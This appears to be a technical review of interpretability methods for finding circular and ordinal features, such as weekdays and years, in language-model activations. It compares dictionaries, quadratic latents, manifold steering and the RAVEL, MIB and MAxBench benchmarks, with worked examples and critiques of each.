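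$$\hat h = \sum_c r_c(h)\,(\mu_c + W_c\,\hat y_c),$$

where $\hat y_c$ is the best estimate of the position inside region $c$.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 million activations for each. The models had 1,000 to 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions. The researchers treat the whole local subspace as the unit because, as in a block, rotating its axes changes nothing. Unlike a block, a region has its own centre, so it needs only two directions, rather than three, to represent the weekday circle when the circle's plane misses the origin.

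Some regions are narrow. One in Llama centres on the word "National", and its directions separate uses such as sports leagues from government committees. Other regions are broad, such as one that covers film genres.

The likelihood partly determines whether all seven weekdays would share a region. If activations lie evenly on a unit circle with no noise, a single Gaussian at the circle's centre has its highest density where there are no points, and its average log-likelihood is −2.14. Seven Gaussians, each covering one arc, raise the average to at least 0.11. The objective therefore favours dividing the circle among several regions if spare ones are available, although noise reduces the gain. Training also starts from K-means clusters, which would probably put well-separated days in different regions.

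The regions that Shafran and colleagues found do seem to divide concepts in this way. They asked a language model whether each of 670 regions shared a theme with its three nearest neighbours. For 61% of the regions at least one neighbour did, and for 20% all three did. Emotions, for example, occupied a group of neighbouring regions, with separate regions for happiness and surprise. Such a group is at least easy to find, because its centres are close together.

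The position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question is the nearest thing to an ordinal variable in their tests. They used labels to select the centres and local directions that carry this variable, then swapped them between prompts. In Gemma, accuracy was 80% with both centres and directions available, but 39% with centres alone. For a city's continent, country and language, centres alone did about as well as both together. The answer position therefore depends on where an activation lies inside its region. The selected components could come from many regions, so this doesn't show that one region holds the whole variable. The test also didn't check whether the positions are in order.

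### Why a mixture cannot represent a sum

Suppose the weekday lies on a circle in one plane and the month on a circle in a second, perpendicular plane. An activation that contains both might be

$$h = (1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1),$$

where the first two coordinates mean Monday and the last two mean some month. Give a mixture one region for each plane, both centred at the origin. Ignoring noise, the weekday region reconstructs $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and the month region reconstructs $(0, 0, 0, 1)$. With responsibilities $r$ and $1-r$, the mixture returns

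$$\hat h = (r,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1-r),$$

with a squared error of $(1-r)^2 + r^2$. The best case is $r = \tfrac12$, which leaves an error of 0.5, or a quarter of the activation's squared length. Simply adding the two contributions would reconstruct $h$ exactly.

*Structuring Sparsity* explains that responsibilities express uncertainty about which single region produced the activation, not how strongly several factors are present at once. An MFA is thus the special case of a block model in which exactly one block is active.

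A mixture can avoid the problem by giving every combination its own region, such as a four-dimensional region for weekday and month together. But the number of combinations grows quickly. In the synthetic test, each activation is the sum of four of 128 factors, which gives about 10.7 million possible combinations.

The MFA's score of 0.38 on that test understates what it had learned. *Structuring Sparsity* kept the learned subspaces but changed how they combine. For each activation, it selected the few subspaces that fit best and solved for all their coordinates jointly by least squares. This additive decoding raised the mean $R^2$ to 0.88. However, it drops the probability model, and the procedure includes an optional short round of further training with block selection, so the improved score may not be due entirely to the original subspaces. Half the factors are straight segments, so the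 average on the curved ones could be as low as 0.76.

How much this matters for language models depends on whether their activations are better described as a choice of one region or as a sum of several contributions. Choosing a region is a sensible first step if the identity of the current word accounts for most of the activation. In the decompositions by Shafran and colleagues, the centre and the local offset were mostly interpretable, and the interpretable parts made up 96% of the total length of all contributions, compared with 29% for standard SAEs. However, the two figures come from different judging procedures, and an MFA has only two parts to judge. A weekday token in a sentence about March may still carry information about both the weekday and the month, and a single region can represent that combination only if its local directions cover both.

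### Small experts in SMixAE

SMixAE, which Francel introduced in 2026, again represents an activation as a sum. It applies a linear map with an offset, followed by a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. It then divides the result into groups called experts and compresses each one to a code of a few numbers. The experts whose codes have the largest norms across the batch stay active, and the decoder adds up their contributions. An expert whose code has at least two numbers can therefore represent a circle.

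On the synthetic sums, *Structuring Sparsity* raised SMixAE's mean $R^2$ from 0.71 to 0.85 by removing the leaky ReLU, which shrank negative values, and by selecting the experts separately for each activation, keeping those with the longest codes. The paper reports both changes together, so it's unclear which mattered more.

The explanation given for the first change is that one-sided codes confine an expert to a wedge of its subspace. This cannot be the whole story, because the leaky ReLU comes before the compression. If $\ell$ is a leaky ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by $a$, then

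$$\ell(x) - \ell(-x) = (1 + a)\,x$$

for both positive and negative $x$. An expert with enough hidden units could pair them up in this way and recover a full signed coordinate. The problem may therefore be that training does not find this solution.

Without the leaky ReLU, everything before the selection step is linear, and the selection rule is the same as in the vanilla block dictionary, so the repaired SMixAE is essentially a block dictionary with factored matrices. Its improvement is better evidence for block selection than for the original SMixAE design. The score is also an average over all the shapes, with no separate result for circles.

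### Quadratic latents

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replace the linear reading of a standard latent with a quadratic one,

$$z_i = h^\top W_i\, h,$$

where $W_i$ is a symmetric matrix. The simplest choice is $W_i = w w^\top$, which gives the squared reading $(w^\top h)^2$ along one direction. Adding two such readings along perpendicular directions gives $x^2 + y^2$, where $x$ and $y$ are the coordinates in their plane.

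On the weekday circle, the two kinds of latent behave very differently:

| Day | $x^2$ | $x^2 + y^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Thursday, Friday | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The latent $x^2 + y^2$ is equally active for all seven days and is zero for an activation with no component in the plane. No latent with a linear reading and a ReLU can do this. But $x^2 + y^2$ detects only that a weekday is present, not which one it is.

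The day has to be recovered from the activation $h$. Projecting $h$ onto the eigenvectors of $W_i$ with nonzero eigenvalues, which span the latent's plane, gives the missing coordinates. Dooms and colleagues plot their latents this way. The quadratic latent thus corresponds to a block's length, and its eigenvectors correspond to the block's directions.

**What the other quadratic latents can add.** The same plane has two more independent quadratic readings. If $\theta$ is the angle on the unit circle, they are

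$$x^2 - y^2 = \cos 2\theta, \qquad 2xy = \sin 2\theta.$$

Together they give the angle only up to a half-turn, so January and July would have the same values. The seven weekdays would remain distinct because no two are exactly opposite, but their order around the circle would become Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday.

This insensitivity to sign comes from the objective. A bilinear autoencoder reconstructs the matrix $hh^\top$ rather than $h$ itself. This matrix contains the product of every pair of coordinates, and these products are the same for $h$ and $-h$. If the circle's centre is away from the origin, some of the products multiply the fixed offset by $x$ or $y$, so the sign is still available in principle.

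The objective also gives a single latent only part of the job. For a point on the unit circle,

$$hh^\top = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}\cos 2\theta & \sin 2\theta\\ \sin 2\theta & -\cos 2\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

The latent for $x^2 + y^2$ accounts for the first matrix, which makes up half of the total squared size. Reconstructing the second matrix takes two more latents. One latent can therefore identify the plane, but the autoencoder needs three to reconstruct the circle's products.

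**Training and sparsity.** The full matrix of products has about a million entries for a 1,024-dimensional activation. Training avoids building it by using the fact that the inner product of $hh^\top$ and $gg^\top$ is simply $(h^\top g)^2$. The sparsity penalty looks at how each latent behaves across a batch of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{density}(z_i) = \frac{\lVert z_i - b_i\rVert_1 / \lVert z_i - b_i\rVert_2 - 1}{\sqrt n - 1}.$$

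Here $z_i$ is the list of the latent's values on the batch, and $b_i$ is a learned resting value. The density is 0 if the latent departs from its resting value on only one token and 1 if it departs equally on all of them. A latent that departs equally on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and not at all on the rest, has density 0.09. Multiplying all the departures by the same factor does not change the density, so training cannot lower the penalty by shrinking them all together.

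Dooms and colleagues also prove that squared latents are naturally selective. For random activations of length one in 1,024 dimensions, a squared reading is about $10^{56}$ times less likely than an ordinary one to exceed 0.5. But this comparison applies the same threshold to two different scales, since a squared reading exceeds 0.5 only when the ordinary reading is above 0.71 or below −0.71. If the ordinary latent's threshold were 0.71, the squared latent would be active twice as often, because it responds to both positive and negative readings.

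**Composite latents.** The paper compares three kinds of latent, each more flexible than the last. An atomic latent squares the projection onto one direction. A composite latent is a weighted sum of a few such squares, drawn from a pool that all latents share. The third kind can use any quadratic form. A circle needs two directions and a sphere needs three, so a fixed number per latent would not suit both. Only 0.1% of the composite weights can be nonzero, but their distribution across latents is learned, so one latent can use two directions and another five.

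Composite latents learn groups of directions during training, whereas Bhalla and colleagues recover groups afterwards from co-activation. Unlike blocks, composites can share directions. They can also give a direction a negative weight, so that the latent responds to one direction unless another is present.

In Qwen 3.5 (0.8B), the composite version reconstructed $hh^\top$ better than the atomic one in every even-numbered layer, and the unrestricted version did better still. At layer 18, five directions captured most of the typical composite latent. These results fit the idea that many features need several directions, but better reconstruction does not show that each latent represents one variable.

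The main evidence on ordered variables is a latent that is active on specific years. When plotted in the latent's three main directions, the years form several overlapping lines or cones. Dooms and colleagues do not report that the years lie in order along a curve. They chose the displayed examples by hand and leave causal tests to future work. They also found that only 15–50% of individual latents matched across autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties, although the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity levels. A plane that has its own latent in one run may therefore be split or merged in another.

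### A rotation that partitions the whole space

Neighbour distance minimisation, which Huang and Hahn proposed in 2025, looks for linear subspaces without labels and without a dictionary. It learns one rotation $R$ of the entire activation space and cuts the rotated coordinates into groups. For each activation and each group, it measures the distance to the nearest other activation using only the coordinates in that group. Training minimises the total,

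$$\min_R\ \sum_g\ \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\min_{h' \neq h}\ \operatorname{dist}\big((Rh)_g,\ (Rh')_g\big)\Big].$$

A rotation preserves the length of every activation, so training can't reduce the distances by shrinking the activations. The method starts with small groups and merges those that still share a lot of information, so nobody has to fix the final sizes in advance.

To see why this can separate variables, suppose the weekday and the month lie on unit circles in two perpendicular planes, and the data contain each of the 84 combinations once. If the partition matches the planes, every activation has a neighbour at distance zero in each group. In the weekday plane, for example, the 12 activations for Monday coincide. If the partition instead mixes the planes equally, one group contains the sum of the two circles' coordinates and the other contains the difference. All 84 combinations then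 land on different points in each group, because the distance between two different weekdays never equals the distance between two different months. Every nearest-neighbour distance is then above zero, so the correct partition has the lower loss.

Neighbour distance minimisation learns from repetition, such as the same weekday appearing with many different months, while DAS learns from the answers the model gives after swaps. A DAS subspace has therefore already affected the model's output during training, but a subspace from neighbour distance minimisation still has to be tested for such an effect. The unsupervised method has the advantage of finding many candidate variables at once, including ones nobody has named. Both methods use rotations, so neither distorts the shapes it finds.

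The partition can hold far fewer subspaces than an overcomplete dictionary, because its subspaces are perpendicular and their dimensions must add up to $d$. GPT-2's 768 dimensions can hold at most 384 planes, while the main block dictionary that Dalili and Mahdavi trained on GPT-2 has 4,096 blocks of six directions. Variables stored in superposition must therefore share subspaces. This does little harm if they never occur together, but the resulting unit may be broad, like the GPT-2 block that covers the whole calendar. Every subspace also contributes to every activation, so whether a subspace is active can't show whether a weekday is present.

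Huang and Hahn linked their subspaces to variables in known GPT-2 circuits. In models of about 2 billion parameters, they found separate subspaces for information from the prompt and for knowledge stored in the weights. These results are relevant to whether the subspaces have a causal role, but they do not test whether any subspace arranges the days or months in a circle.

### Distances to prototypes in SpaDE

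In 2025, Hindupur and colleagues described two weaknesses of standard SAEs that SpaDE addresses. A ReLU latent responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot isolate a concept whose activations are surrounded by those of another. Standard SAEs can also handle concepts of different dimensions poorly. TopK, for instance, uses the same number of latents for all of them.

Each SpaDE latent has a prototype $p_i$, which is a point in activation space. Its activity depends on the squared distance to that point:

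$$z = \operatorname{sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\lVert h - p_1\rVert_2^2,\ \dots,\ -\lambda\lVert h - p_m\rVert_2^2\big).$$

Sparsemax converts a list of scores into non-negative numbers that sum to one, setting the lowest scores to exactly zero. The number of active latents can therefore vary, and a concept with more dimensions can use more of them.

However, SpaDE still splits a circle across several units. Suppose seven prototypes sit at the days of the week on a unit circle, and the decoder uses the same points. With a large enough $\lambda$, each day activates only its own latent, and a point halfway between two adjacent days activates both of theirs equally. The decoder therefore places that point on the straight line between the two days, at a radius of 0.90 instead of 1. More prototypes would reduce this error by tiling the circle more finely.

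The tiling handles changes in radius better than a ReLU with a fixed threshold. If the prototypes all have the same length, moving an activation away from the centre does not change which prototype is closest, so the same day's latent remains the most active. SpaDE is therefore a reasonable way to separate a weekday cluster from unrelated clusters around it, but recovering the whole week still requires regrouping its latents.

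### A curve through labelled averages

If the values of a variable are known, one can skip the search for a subspace and fit the shape directly. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, do this for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. For weekdays, the procedure is as follows:

1. Ask all 49 questions that combine a starting day with an offset from one to seven, and record the layer-28 activation at the last token.
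2. Reduce these activations to 64 dimensions with PCA.
3. Average the activations of all questions with the same correct answer.
4. Give each average a coordinate, using its angle in the first two principal components.
5. Fit a closed cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the seven averages.

Letters and ages don't wrap around, so they are fitted with an open spline, and their coordinates come from their known order. The unit is the curve $s(u)$. Its single coordinate $u$ matches the intrinsic dimension of the variable, however many directions the curve spans, whereas a subspace containing the curve also contains points off it.

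The spline passes through every average, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the variable has the assumed shape. Because the coordinates are supplied by hand, one could shuffle the ages and still draw a smooth curve through the averages. A better check would be to fit the curve without some of the ages and measure how far their averages lie from it.

Step 3 of this route requires a label giving the value for each prompt, and an open curve also requires the order of the values. The order of weekdays and months can come from the activations, but only because their averages already form a near-circular loop in the first two components. Whether the curve is closed or open is another assumption, and *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* offers a way to compare such hypotheses. In a case study of temporal reasoning, it found circles, lines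 and clusters for different features, so a smooth curve isn't always the right choice.

### Steering along the curve

A straight path between two days cuts across the circle. On the unit circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. The line is also nearest to Tuesday or Wednesday for just 29% of its length, compared with two-thirds for the arc. We should therefore expect the straight path to jump from the first day to the last, with a weak weekday signal in between.

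Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two kinds of path by moving from one average to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed in order, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-neighbouring values, and near the middle all unrelated tokens together were sometimes more likely than any single value.

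They scored this by fitting a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities, again using one average per answer, and measuring how far the outputs along each steering path strayed from this curve. In the table, lower deviations are better. The first two columns give the correlation between distances in the activations and distances along the output curve.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation, along the curve | Deviation, straight line |
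|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Following the curve reduced the deviation by a factor of about 2.8 on average, and the reduction was similar for cyclic and sequential variables. This is the most direct evidence here that an ordinal variable such as age works as one unit whose position controls the output.

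The comparison is somewhat unfair to straight-line steering. Steering along the curve changes only the 64 PCA dimensions of the prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaces the whole activation with a blend of two averages, which also removes information specific to the prompt. That loss may account for some of the extra deviation, and running both methods within the same 64 dimensions would show how much.

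A second experiment avoids part of this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve, then searched for activations that would produce those outputs. The search did not use the fitted activation curve as its target, but the resulting paths followed that curve better than straight lines did. The $R^2$ was 0.77 for weekdays (0.42 for straight lines), 0.75 for months (0.32), and 0.78 for letters (0.23). The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 (0.24), so their curve explains only about half of the recovered path's shape.

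Following the curve also helps only at the points in between. Someone who only wants to change Monday to Thursday can go straight to Thursday's average, which is where both methods end. The curve matters for a gradual change, such as making a person slightly older.

Layer 28 is close to the end of the model, where the last token already holds the answer, so it is less surprising that activations and output probabilities have similar shapes there. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments control the output directly. They have not steered an intermediate variable of the kind DAS can target, such as the starting day before the model adds the offset.

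**Two coordinates at once.** The same approach extends to surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the positions of a 5 × 5 grid, and the model learned which words were neighbours from long random walks across it. They then fitted a smooth surface to the average activation for each position. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the row or the column with little effect on the other. A one-dimensional curve can't test this kind of exclusivity. They also fitted a 9 × 9 cylinder, which combines a circular coordinate with an ordered one. Distances along its surface had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.81 for straight-line distances. Both surfaces used the true positions as coordinates, so they needed even more labelling than the curves.

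**Beliefs about numbers.** In the experiments described so far, the value is a word or number the model is about to write. Sarfati and colleagues (February 2026) instead studied ordered quantities that the model has to infer. They gave Llama 3.2 a series of numbers drawn from a normal distribution and had it continue the series, which requires estimating the distribution's mean and standard deviation. With enough examples, the activations for different means and standard deviations formed curved shapes.

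Steering in a straight line to change the mean could also change the standard deviation of the numbers the model produced. Interventions that accounted for the curvature kept the outputs closer to the intended normal distribution. This suggests that curvature matters for more than calendar words, but the experiment again depended on ordered labels, since Sarfati and colleagues had chosen the mean and standard deviation behind every prompt.

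## Labelled and unlabelled methods compared on the same tasks

Most of the papers described so far test their own method on their own task, so it is hard to tell how a subspace learned from labels compares with one found without them. The benchmarks RAVEL, MIB and MAxBench run both kinds of method on shared tasks. Few of their variables are ordinal and even fewer are circular, so their headline scores mostly reflect performance on other kinds of variable.

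### RAVEL: attributes of cities and people

Huang and colleagues built RAVEL in 2024 from cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with 23 attributes in total. Each method has to find the part of Llama 2 7B's activation at the last token of a name that holds one attribute. The overall score is again the average of Cause (whether the chosen attribute changes as intended) and Iso (whether the others stay the same).

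Ordinary DAS trains only for the first of these. Multi-task DAS, which the same paper introduced, adds a term for the second. If $A$ is the chosen attribute and $\mathcal{A}$ is the full set, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^*),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^*)$ is the cross-entropy of the original answer about attribute $A^*$ after the swap. The table gives the overall scores, in per cent.

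| Method | Unseen names | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Raw neurons, chosen by a learned mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Raw neurons, multi-task mask | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The labelled methods scored higher than the unlabelled ones. The SAE and PCA did worse than a swap that changes nothing, which would score about 50.

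The comparison put the SAE at a disadvantage in two ways. Swapping latents requires decoding the activation again, which adds reconstruction error, while the rotation DAS uses can be undone exactly. The latents were also chosen with a linear classifier that predicts the attribute, whereas DAS was trained directly on the outcome of swaps. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the latents were chosen rather than the latents themselves.

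RAVEL's ordinal attributes are more relevant here. The next table shows Cause and then Iso for unseen names, with two categorical attributes for comparison.

| Attribute | SAE latents | DAS | Multi-task DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 17.4 / 92.1 | 63.2 / 52.7 | 47.6 / 91.4 |
| Longitude | 21.2 / 93.3 | 56.6 / 50.3 | 46.0 / 93.1 |
| Award year | 0.7 / 79.8 | 5.0 / 57.1 | 4.0 / 83.6 |
| Birth year | 0.7 / 80.1 | 2.3 / 72.7 | 2.0 / 85.2 |
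| Continent | 15.2 / 82.5 | 86.4 / 67.3 | 69.2 / 92.1 |
| Country | 70.0 / 40.4 | 83.8 / 30.1 | 65.6 / 82.7 |

The SAE and multi-task DAS have almost the same Iso scores on latitude and longitude, which makes comparing them there unusually fair. Multi-task DAS changes the attribute more than twice as often as the SAE. Plain DAS changes it even more often, but it also disturbs the other attributes about half the time.

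Nearly every swap failed for birth year and award year, but this is weak evidence about ordinal variables in general. A linear probe at layer 7, the layer used for these swaps, predicted the birth year of unseen people only 1% of the time. PCA, which usually did best with its largest subspaces, changed the birth year in only 2.3% of swaps. An unseen person's birth year was probably not available at that layer and token for any method to find. With familiar people and unseen prompts, multi-task DAS changed the award year in 27.4% of swaps and the birth year in 12.3%.

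These scores also give little evidence about whether the methods recover compact units. The DAS subspaces had between 32 and 2,048 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, and for most attributes 512 or 2,048 worked best. The scores don't measure whether latitudes lie in order along a curve. Longitude wraps around the globe, but RAVEL treats it as a plain number and never tests the wraparound.

### MIB: the same supervision for choosing features

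*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) removed one of RAVEL's confounds by training a mask to choose among SAE latents, principal components or raw neurons, using the same swaps and counterfactual answers that trained DAS. The only remaining difference in supervision is that DAS also learns the directions, while the mask selects from a fixed set.

The tasks include multiple-choice questions, two-digit addition and the city attributes from RAVEL. For the multiple-choice questions, one target is the position of the correct answer, from 1 to 4. If the correct option is fourth in the base prompt and second in the source prompt, replacing the base's position with the source's should make the model give the letter beside the base's second option. The letters differ between the two prompts, so copying the source's answer letter would give a different result.

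The scores below are IIA, the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer, for Llama 3.1 8B at each method's best layer. MCQA is a set of simple questions about the colours of objects, and ARC here means the easier half of a set of school science questions.

| Variable | Kind | DAS | Raw neurons | PCA | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, MCQA | Ordinal | 91 | 73 | 74 | 65 | 68 |
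| Answer position, ARC | Ordinal | 84 | 82 | 83 | 67 | 72 |
| Answer letter, MCQA | Categorical | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Answer letter, ARC | Categorical | 99 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Carried 1 in addition | Yes or no | 65 | 58 | 56 | 55 | 45 |
| Continent | Categorical | 83 | 80 | 74 | 72 | 62 |
| Country | Categorical | 64 | 59 | 54 | 57 | 53 |
| Language | Categorical | 70 | 64 | 57 | 57 | 57 |

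Another task uses GPT-2 and two yes-or-no variables, the position and identity of a repeated name. Scores are squared errors, so lower is better. DAS scored 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity, compared with 2.22 and 2.35 for raw neurons and 2.24 and 2.33 for PCA. There is no score for an SAE.

SAE latents did worst on the only ordinal variable, below even a swap of the whole activation. The mask could select any number of latents, so splitting the variable across latents should not have hurt their score by itself. The size of DAS's lead is less certain, because it beat raw neurons by 18 points on one set of questions but by only two on the other. The first set had only about 100 examples, and Mueller and colleagues think this small sample also harmed PCA.

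Half of the city prompts ask about an attribute that should stay the same, so a swap that does nothing would get about half of them right. DAS's 64% for country is a modest improvement on that. For the carry, every method was at chance on Gemma 2 2B and only somewhat better on Llama. The models may not compute a carry at all, or may represent it in a way that no linear subspace isolates.

MIB contains no circular variable, and its one ordinal variable has only four values. The swaps test whether the model uses the right position, but not whether it represents position 2 as lying between 1 and 3, so four unrelated codes would score as well as four points along a curve. High accuracy on a continent or a letter is even less informative about how the model arranges the days of the week.

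Shafran and colleagues later ran their mixtures of factor analysers on MIB's multiple-choice and city tasks. The mixtures beat the mask on raw neurons in five of eight comparisons and often came close to DAS. This is the best result in MIB for multidimensional units learned without labels, although the method still used labels to choose which centres and directions to swap. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition built around MIB, cites an entry that adds non-linear modules to DAS. A higher IIA from such a method would need careful controls, because Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can reach a high IIA even on a model that cannot do the task.

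### MAxBench: sampling from a recovered shape

MAxBench, by Appapogu and colleagues, compares ten methods on Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, at one layer per model. It covers six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week (a circular variable) and calendar years (an ordinal variable).

Its sampling test has four steps:

1. Collect activations at the token just before a concept word, in sentences such as "The day immediately following the weekend in many calendars is Monday", and fit the shape to them.
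2. Draw a random point $p$ from the shape. For an affine subspace, $p = b + Lz$, where $b$ is the offset, the columns of $L$ are perpendicular unit directions and $z$ is Gaussian. For a closed curve, choose a position along it uniformly at random.
3. While the model answers an unrelated instruction, replace its activation $h$ with $(1-\alpha)h + \alpha p$. The strength $\alpha$ shrinks as the answer gets longer.
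4. Repeat this for 30 points on each of five instructions, which gives 150 answers.

Another language model then grades the answers. The concept score is 2 if an answer clearly mentions a day of the week, 1 if a day's name appears in another sense (such as a dog called Friday) and 0 otherwise. The grader also scores fluency and adherence to the instruction from 0 to 2.

The diversity score measures how evenly the answers cover the possible values. If $q_i$ is the share of mentions that name day $i$, it is

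$$\text{diversity} = -\frac{2}{\log 7}\sum_{i=1}^{7} q_i\log q_i .$$

It is 2 if all seven days are equally common and 0 if only one appears. The final MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of the four scores, so a low value on any one of them lowers it sharply.

A moderate loss of diversity has much less effect. If the answers name only Monday to Friday, in equal shares, diversity is still 1.65, and the final score is 1.90 with full marks on everything else. With only four days, the final score is 1.82. A shape that never produces three of the seven days can therefore still score 1.8, and differences of a few hundredths between good methods mean little.

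### Scores for days and years

The next table shows the final scores for days of the week. In the methods "centred on the concept average", $b$ is the mean activation for the concept.

| Method | Centre | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| Spline, all days available | On the curve | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Spline, some days withheld | On the curve | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
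| Factor analysis | Concept average | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| Difference of means, all pairs of days | Concept average | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| PCA | Concept average | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| Linear probe | Concept average | 1.79 | 1.80 | 1.71 |
| Low-rank probe | Concept average | 1.77 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | Centre of one region | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| SAE latents | Origin | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
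| Difference of means, one direction | Origin | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| ReFT, one direction | Origin | 1.33 | 1.15 | 0.73 |

Prompting instructs the model to talk about days of the week. Factor analysis fits the mixture with a single region, using only the concept's activations. ReFT trains one direction to make the model write about the concept.

The spline's 1.93 on Gemma-3-27B is the only score in the table that beats prompting, but the spline used all seven days, while the affine methods had some days withheld. When days are withheld from the spline too, it ties with the best affine method on Gemma-3-27B and scores below all five affine methods on Llama and Qwen. These results therefore don't show that a curve describes the week better than a flat subspace does.

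The diversity score cannot show this because it does not depend on the order of the days. Shuffling their names around the curve would not change any $q_i$, so the score would stay the same.

The mixture may have collapsed on Llama because Appapogu and colleagues trained it on general text and then used only the region most specific to the concept. If the days occupy several neighbouring regions, one region can't produce all of them. But choosing the wrong region could also give a score of 0.32, and the paper does not distinguish between the two explanations.

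The benchmark provides much less on years. The paper plots the scores for years against subspace dimension but does not tabulate them, and it did not run the spline on years, although the method would apply. Across all the concepts together, multidimensional methods beat single directions, and the affine methods' scores changed little with dimension. The models usually predicted the right year in the sentences used for fitting, with an accuracy of 94.8% for Gemma-3-27B, 99.1% for Qwen and 88.5% for Llama. A useful test for an ordinal variable would also measure how far each generated year is from the intended one, but with random sampling there is no intended year.

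### The role of the offset

SAE latents scored far below the affine methods on days, but they also started from a different place. The blended activation can be written as

$$h' = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha b + \alpha Lz .$$

For the affine methods, the middle term moves every activation towards the average for days of the week, whatever the value of $z$. For the SAE, $b = 0$ and this term disappears. The intervention then weakens the original activation and adds a random vector that is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. A ReLU latent is never negative, so it could not produce half of the values drawn for it.

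The DAYS table is consistent with the offset having a large effect. A subspace built from several SAE latents and a single difference-of-means direction, both centred on the origin, scored within 0.02 of each other on all three models. Removing the offset from the affine methods also lowered their scores on every model.

The control with random points around the concept average tests whether that average alone is enough. The next table gives averages over all six concepts, including years.

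| | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five affine methods | 1.54–1.59 | 1.35–1.45 | 1.17–1.23 | 1.22–1.26 |
| SAE latents, no offset | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Random directions around the average | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Fluency with random directions | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.64 | 0.27 |

The centre accounts for most of the result only on Gemma-3-1B. On the other three models, random directions do much worse than fitted ones, so the directions seem to matter too. This is less certain for Llama and Qwen, where fluency was low, because random noise in thousands of dimensions can garble the text even if the centre is right. Gemma-3-27B gives cleaner evidence because its text stayed fairly fluent, yet its concept score was only 0.36 out of 2.

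On Llama, the SAE trails the affine methods by about 0.1 or less across all the concepts, but by 0.35 to 0.41 on days. The offset is missing for every concept, so something about the days, or about how the paper chose latents for them, probably also contributes to the larger gap.

One possible cause is the selection rule, which ranks latents by how well they separate sentences about to name a day from other sentences. It uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none. If half the sentences are about days and the seven days are equally common, a latent that fires on every Monday sentence and nothing else scores only about 0.28. A latent that detects days in general, but not which one, can score close to 1. The rule therefore favours latents that identify the concept over latents that distinguish its values. The paper also allowed at most four directions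 for days, which may be too few for a variable that a standard SAE spreads over many latents.

The comparison would be fairer if the SAE subspace had the same offset as the others and its latents were chosen by how well they predict the particular day.

### What the sampling scores leave open

A high diversity score does not show that the method can set a chosen day, because each point is random and no step compares the day the model writes with the day the point should represent. The offset could make the model write about the week without the point determining which day it names. A simple check would be to use the same point with several instructions and see whether the model names the same day each time. A stronger check would be to use the average activation for Friday and count how often the answer mentions Friday.

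On Gemma-3-27B, and for some methods on Qwen, a control list of unrelated nouns, such as "king", "rain" and "door", scored higher on MAxBench than some of the real concepts. Such a list should not lie in a meaningful low-dimensional shape, so part of the score reflects how easily certain words can be inserted into an answer. The benchmark also tests only five instructions, and for each method it picks the dimension that scores highest on them.

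### Designing a direct comparison

No published study appears to test DAS and a block-sparse dictionary on the same circular or ordinal variable. MAxBench includes neither method. RAVEL and MIB include DAS, but they compare it with dictionaries whose units are single directions. In the nearest substitute, Engels and colleagues compared a labelled weekday probe with a plane regrouped from SAE latents, but they used neither DAS nor a block-sparse dictionary.

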